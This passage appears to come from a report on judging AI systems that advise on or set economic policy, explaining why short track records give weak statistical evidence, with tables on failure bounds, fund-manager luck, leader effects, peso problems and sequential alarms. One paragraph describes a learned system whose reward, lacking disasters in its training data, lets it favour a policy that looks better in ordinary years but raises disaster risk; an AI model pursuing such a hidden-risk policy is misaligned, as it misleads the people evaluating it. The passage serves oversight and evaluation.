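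After the first disagreement, the economy moves further with each meeting from the one the system's advice would have produced, so its later decisions respond to inflation that it might have prevented. If the committee holds the interest rate at 4% at four meetings and the system recommends 4.5% each time, it has recommended one half-point rise, not four. Recording the recommended rate avoids counting the same rise four times, but it does not show what the system would have recommended at the fourth meeting if the committee had followed its advice at the first.

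Shadow running also cannot show how firms and investors would react if the system were in charge, because they never see its recommendations and so cannot adjust their prices in response. Observing those reactions would require giving the system real influence.

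## How much a short track record can show

Suppose a central bank gives an AI system real influence over its interest rate, and the economy comes through the next three recessions well. Suppose also that an evaluator can fairly score each recession as a success or failure for the system. With only three results, the evaluator can draw only limited statistical conclusions.

### What a clean record rules out

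A system with a failure rate of p gets through n independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the p that makes this probability 5%:

| Episodes without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. A system that fails 63% of the time would succeed in three episodes out of three one time in twenty, so three successes cannot rule out a failure rate that high. For records of a dozen episodes or more, dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives roughly the same limit.

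The United States had twelve recessions between 1945 and 2020, or one every 75 months on average, according to *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates the country's recessions. A system that had handled all twelve well could still have a failure rate as high as 22%, and one failure among the twelve would raise that limit to 34%. The last recession in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* ended in April 2020, so a system launched since then has no recession on its record.

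### How many recessions a comparison takes

Showing that a system is better than another takes more data than showing that it is not terrible. In the earlier example of 70% and 50% success rates, an evaluator might want a test that passes a 50% system at most 5% of the time and a 70% system at least 80% of the time. This takes 37 episodes, with a pass mark of 24 successes. A 50% system would then pass 4.9% of the time and a 70% system 81% of the time.

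At one recession every 75 months, 37 recessions take 231 years. The NBER's whole chronology, which starts in 1854, contains about 34.

A shorter test is possible, but a good system would usually fail it, so failure would be little reason to reject the system. With twelve recessions, the pass mark has to be ten successes to keep false passes below 5%, and a system that succeeds 70% of the time would reach that mark only 25% of the time.

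The number of episodes needed depends heavily on the gap between the two systems' success rates. Telling a 90% system from a 50% one takes eight episodes, while telling 60% from 50% takes more than 150, which would take over 900 years to accumulate if each episode is a recession. All these figures also assume that the evaluator knows the weaker system's success rate. If that rate must be estimated from separate episodes, comparing 70% with 50% takes about 74 episodes for each system. Scoring both systems on the same recessions would reduce that number, but the results of the system not in charge would be estimates.

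### Starting beliefs and three successes

A government cannot wait two centuries, but it can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the available results should change its mind. Each success multiplies the odds that the system succeeds 70% of the time rather than 50% by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Three successes multiply the odds by 2.74, so even odds become 2.74 to 1, a probability of 73%.

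Even odds are only one possible starting point:

| Starting probability of the better system | After three successes | After eight successes and four failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 18% |
| 25% | 48% | 39% |
| 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 75% | 89% | 85% |
| 90% | 96% | 95% |

A sceptic who starts at 10% and an enthusiast who starts at 90% are still far apart after three successes. The record in the last column is roughly what a 70% system would achieve over 75 years, but it moves beliefs less than three straight successes do. One failure cancels about one and a half successes, so a realistic mixed record builds confidence slowly. Someone who starts at even odds needs nine successes in a row to reach 95%, and someone who starts at 10% needs sixteen.

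An evaluator therefore needs to justify the starting probability separately, and can do so with simulations, live forecasts or the system's answers to hypothetical situations. The evaluator should write the probability down before the results arrive and report how the conclusion changes with different starting values.

### Why more quarters add little

Quarterly figures seem to offer a way out, since twenty years contain 80 of them. But inflation this quarter is usually close to inflation last quarter, so each new figure adds only a little information. If ρ is the correlation between one quarter and the next, the number of independent quarters that would determine the average equally well is about

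n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

| Correlation between neighbouring quarters | Independent quarters in 80 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 2 |

The formula assumes that each quarter's value equals ρ times the previous one plus an independent disturbance, and that ρ and the typical size of the disturbances stay the same. It is an approximation for long records. At a correlation of 0.9, the exact figure for 80 quarters is 4.8.

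The loss function uses squared gaps, which are less persistent than the gaps themselves. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution and the gaps have a quarter-to-quarter correlation (ρ) of 0.9, the squared gaps have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81. The 80 quarters in the Bundesbank's comparison of learned rules with the Fed then give about as much information about the average squared gap as eight independent quarters would. Short records also tend to give too low an estimate of ρ. For the average gap, an evaluator who estimated 0.85 when the true value was 0.9 would count more than six independent quarters instead of four.

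Ignoring this persistence can produce apparent effects where none exist. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) shuffled US mayors' terms within each city, which removed any real connection between the terms and employment. The identity of the mayor still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment, because cities differ in size and change slowly, so almost any way of dividing their histories into blocks produces blocks that differ. Even after removing each city's average, mayors appeared to explain 34% of the variation.

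Their remedy is to compare the real terms with many shuffled versions, keeping each term intact. The real terms explained no more than the shuffled ones, so they found no evidence that mayors matter for employment. An evaluator could do the same with an AI system's periods in charge, if there are enough of them and they vary in length.

Adding countries has a similar limit, because recessions often hit many of them together. If each pair of n countries has a correlation of r, the group provides as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent countries. The 38 members of the OECD would be equivalent to about two independent countries at a correlation of 0.5, and between four and five at 0.2.

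### Luck and skill among fund managers

Investment funds are the best-studied case of short track records, and they have advantages for this purpose that economic policy lacks. Thousands of managers publish frequent results, measured in money against a known benchmark, and investors have strong reasons to find the good managers.

The usual measure is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that return. A similar ratio works for returns above a benchmark. A manager who beats the market by 2 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5. If each year is independent, the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, grows with the square root of time:

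t = ratio × √years

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2, which this manager should reach after (2/0.5)² = 16 years. Luck could push the result either way, so the chance of reaching 2 by then is only about half, and raising it to 80% takes 32 years.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) asked whether US equity funds include more outstanding performers than luck would produce. They used bootstrap simulations, which resample actual returns to build many artificial histories in which no manager has any skill. If the best real funds do no better than the best simulated funds, luck alone could explain their results. Fama and French found that few funds had enough skill to cover their costs. When they added back the costs in funds' expense ratios, they found evidence of both good and bad managers at the extremes. Chicago Booth's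 *Measuring Chance* reports that they expect a portfolio of low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

Harvey and Liu (2022) dispute even this conclusion in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. They show that the Fama-French test can miss funds with economically large skill, and that a rival test from 2006 finds skill far too often when none exists. Finance researchers can disagree about skill even across thousands of funds, so a verdict on one policy system after a few years deserves little confidence.

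A single year of results is very weak evidence of skill. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites research that attributes about 92% of the differences in fund performance to random noise. If that figure is right, a fund that beat the average by 10 points last year would be expected to owe only 0.8 points of that to skill. Investors would do better to rely on the smaller number than to take the 10 points at face value.

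### Choosing the best of many systems

Ministries are likely to hear about a system because it did well, which makes its record weaker evidence. Suppose twenty developers each offer a system that is no better than a coin toss, and each system faces three episodes. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. A single system chosen in advance needs five straight successes to distinguish it from a coin toss at the 5% level, and a system picked as the best of twenty needs nine.

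David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado worked out the size of this effect for investment strategies in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). If N strategies are all useless and their results are independent, the best one should have a t-statistic of about

(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

where z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The formula gives these values:

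| Useless strategies tried | Expected t-statistic of the best | Chance that at least one exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 37% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |

Luck alone would therefore produce a t-statistic of about 2 in the best of 20 back-tests. The two researchers also calculated, with Jonathan Borwein and Qiji Jim Zhu, that trying about 45 independent variants on five years of data is enough to expect the best one to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck.

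The correction requires a complete count of what the developers tried, including abandoned versions, alternative prompts and different weights in the loss function. Several variants that behave alike count as fewer separate trials. A ministry that sees only the best-performing version cannot calculate the correction, so it has to guess how much to discount the record or start a new one.

### Whether national leaders affect growth

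Economists have also tried to measure how much individual decision-makers affect whole economies. National leaders are good subjects for this because they influence far more than interest rates and there have been more than a thousand of them since 1945.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studies 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the economy did not cause these changes of leader. It compares growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth should vary about as much as changes at other times. Their variance was 31% larger, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

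Growth did not rise or fall on average after these deaths, because some successors were better and others worse. The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, though Jones and Olken note that their test would miss the influence of leaders who resemble their successors.

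So leaders differ, at least in autocracies. But knowing that some are better does not identify them. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution. After removing the growth common to a leader's region in each year, they calculate

estimate = ψ × (growth under the leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)

where γ here is a weight between 0 and 1 that allows for the country's own trend. The shrinkage factor ψ is

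ψ = V(leader) / [V(leader) + (1 − γ) × V(country) + V(noise)/T]

V is the variance of each component, and T is the leader's years in office. A short term or a volatile economy makes ψ small, so the estimate stays close to zero.

In the simulations, the standard deviation is 1.5 points for leaders, 1 for countries and 5 for yearly noise. With γ at its average of 0.57, a leader who serves for six years gets a ψ of about 0.33, so if adjusted growth was 3 points above normal, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is 1 point, with a 95% range from −1.4 to 3.4. Even after twenty years of such growth, the range would still include zero, running from −0.2 to 3.6.

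The simulations also reveal how misleading a raw average is. Easterly and Pennings knew each simulated leader's true contribution, so they could measure the typical error of three methods:

| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average growth during the leader's term | 3.22 |
| Assume that every leader contributes nothing | 1.50 |
| Shrinkage formula | 1.28 |

Ignoring the growth record beats taking it at face value, and the best formula improves only slightly on ignoring it.

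In real data from 1951 to 2014, Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish the contributions to growth of 602 of 646 leaders from zero. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, was one of the 602, because growth in China was volatile and was also high under most of its other leaders. Raoul Cédras, who took power in Haiti in a coup, had the largest clearly negative contribution, but his rule brought crippling foreign sanctions, so the result does not show how good his economic decisions were. The published version of the study, *Leader value added* (2025), uses a more robust method for the uncertainty ranges and still finds that few leaders stand out.

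It would be harder to use economic growth to judge a system that sets interest rates than to judge a president. Easterly and Pennings put the yearly noise in growth at 2.6 percentage points in established democracies. If a system raised annual growth by half a point, a very large effect for monetary policy, its expected t-statistic would reach 2 after about 110 years.

Berry and Fowler's results suggest where track records are informative. They found that US governors affect fiscal policy and crime but not overall prosperity, and that the largest effects were among sports coaches. A coach's results arrive every week during the season, under fixed rules and against known opponents. A tax authority's record on audits is more like a coach's record than a central bank's record on recessions is.

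### Disasters missing from the record

The calculations so far treat every episode as a draw from the same pool. The most important events may be too rare to appear in the pool at all. Suppose that a financial disaster has a 2% chance of striking each year, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Loss in an ordinary year | Loss in a disaster year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 10 | 1.18 |
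| Risky | 0.8 | 30 | 1.38 |

The risky policy might keep interest rates low and let banks and households build up debt. It does better in every ordinary year but worse on average because of occasional disasters. A ten-year trial has an 82% chance of including no disaster, in which case the evaluator would see the risky policy do better every year and wrongly choose it. Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, whose market price reflected the risk of a devaluation long before one happened.

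Fund managers can exploit the same gap. Cochrane and Moskowitz point out in *Luck versus Skill* that a fund can earn apparently better returns by borrowing to invest, which takes no skill, so researchers have to adjust for risk before they look for ability. The same thing can happen with a learned system that has no intention to deceive. If its training data contain no disaster, its reward doesn't discourage a policy that would make one worse. The Bundesbank study's data, for example, stop just before the financial crisis.

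Extending the trial is impractical because it would take 149 years without a disaster to rule out, at 95% confidence, an annual disaster risk above 2%. The evaluator instead has to look for warning signs that appear in ordinary years, such as rising debt, and test the system on simulated disasters, despite the weaknesses of simulations.

### Updates and replaced versions

Operators can replace an AI system's model overnight, whereas a human leader remains the same person throughout a term. The record from before the replacement is then partly that of a different system. If a version is used for one year, the chance that a recession begins in that time is only about 15%, so with regular updates, few versions may ever face one.

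Old results still have some value if the new version behaves similarly. Suppose the old version had no failures in twelve episodes, so its failure rate is at most 22%. The evaluator then runs both versions on a large set of test situations and finds that their decisions differ in 10% of them. In the worst case, the new version fails wherever it differs, so its failure rate could be as high as 32%. This limit holds only if the test situations represent those that the system will face. If the differences are concentrated in banking crises, the overall figure of 10% would understate how often the two versions differ in a crisis.

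An evaluator who cannot compare the versions can instead give less weight to the old record. Counting each of the twelve episodes as half an episode raises the limit from 22% to 39%. The evaluator should state that the choice of one half is a judgement.

Updates also introduce a subtler bias. If operators replace a version whenever it fails, the version in service always has a clean record, however bad the developers' systems are in general. Easterly and Pennings worried about a similar bias, because countries are more likely to replace their leaders when growth is low. They found that this hardly affected their estimates, since one percentage point less growth raised the chance of a change by only half a percentage point. Operators who withdraw a system after one visible failure would create a far stronger link between failure and replacement. The evaluator should therefore keep the results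 of every version, including the withdrawn ones, and treat changes to the prompt or the data feed as updates too.

### Checking results as they arrive

Anyone running a policy system for decades would check the results along the way, but the usual significance tests assume a single look, at a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false positive, and more looks raise it further.

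Sequential tests solve this problem. In the simplest version, the evaluator keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1.4 after each success and by 0.6 after each failure, and declares the system better than a coin toss if the score ever reaches 20. If the system's true success rate is 50%, the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, however often the evaluator checks it.

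The multipliers are the same as in the Bayesian calculation, but the guarantee does not depend on a starting belief. A 70% system would need between 36 and 41 episodes on average to reach a score of 20, about as many as the fixed test. The evaluator can save time by also stopping when the score falls very low. Abraham Wald, who developed this kind of test in the 1940s, gave approximate limits for it. To match the error rates of the 37-episode test, the evaluator would accept the system at a score of 16 and reject it at 0.21. The test would take about 23 episodes on average for a 70% system and 15 for a 50% one. At one recession every six years, that is still roughly a century or more.

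Continuous monitoring is much more useful as an alarm. Suppose a central bank will tolerate clearly wrong decisions at no more than 5% of meetings. The evaluator scores each decision against independent forecasts, as in the test of single decisions. Starting from an alarm score of 1, the evaluator multiplies it by 6 after a wrong decision (0.3/0.05) and by 0.74 after a sound one (0.7/0.95). The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20, so two wrong decisions in the first three meetings will trigger it. If the system is wrong 30% of the time, the alarm takes between 9 and 15 meetings on average to sound, which is less than two years at eight meetings a year. If the risk of a wrong decision never exceeds 5% at any meeting, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the system's whole life.

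### Faults that appear quickly

The alarm works fast because it tests for a large fault in something that happens at every meeting, which is the kind of fault a short record can reveal.

Broken constraints are the easiest failures to find. If operators have told a system never to move the interest rate by more than one point at a meeting, a single larger move proves that it can break the rule, without a comparison group or a model of the economy. A year of eight meetings without a violation is only weak evidence that the system will follow the rule, since it is compatible with a violation rate of up to 31%. Thousands of test queries without a violation can lower that limit, at least for situations like those in the queries.

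A short track record can also reveal bad forecasts. If a system's forecasts have a bias of b and random errors with a standard deviation of s, the bias should reach a t-statistic of 2 after (2s/b)² independent forecasts. If s is 1 point, a bias of 1 point takes four forecasts to reach that level, while a bias of 0.1 takes 400. Stated ranges are just as easy to check. If a system's 90% ranges were accurate, the probability of four or more of the first ten outcomes falling outside them would be 1.3%.

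The forecasts have to be independent, which favours short horizons. Twelve monthly forecasts of inflation a year ahead cover overlapping periods, so one surprise in energy prices can make most of them wrong. An evaluator can learn within a year or so that a system badly misjudges next month's inflation, but it takes much longer to learn that it misjudges inflation two years ahead, the horizon that matters most for interest rates.
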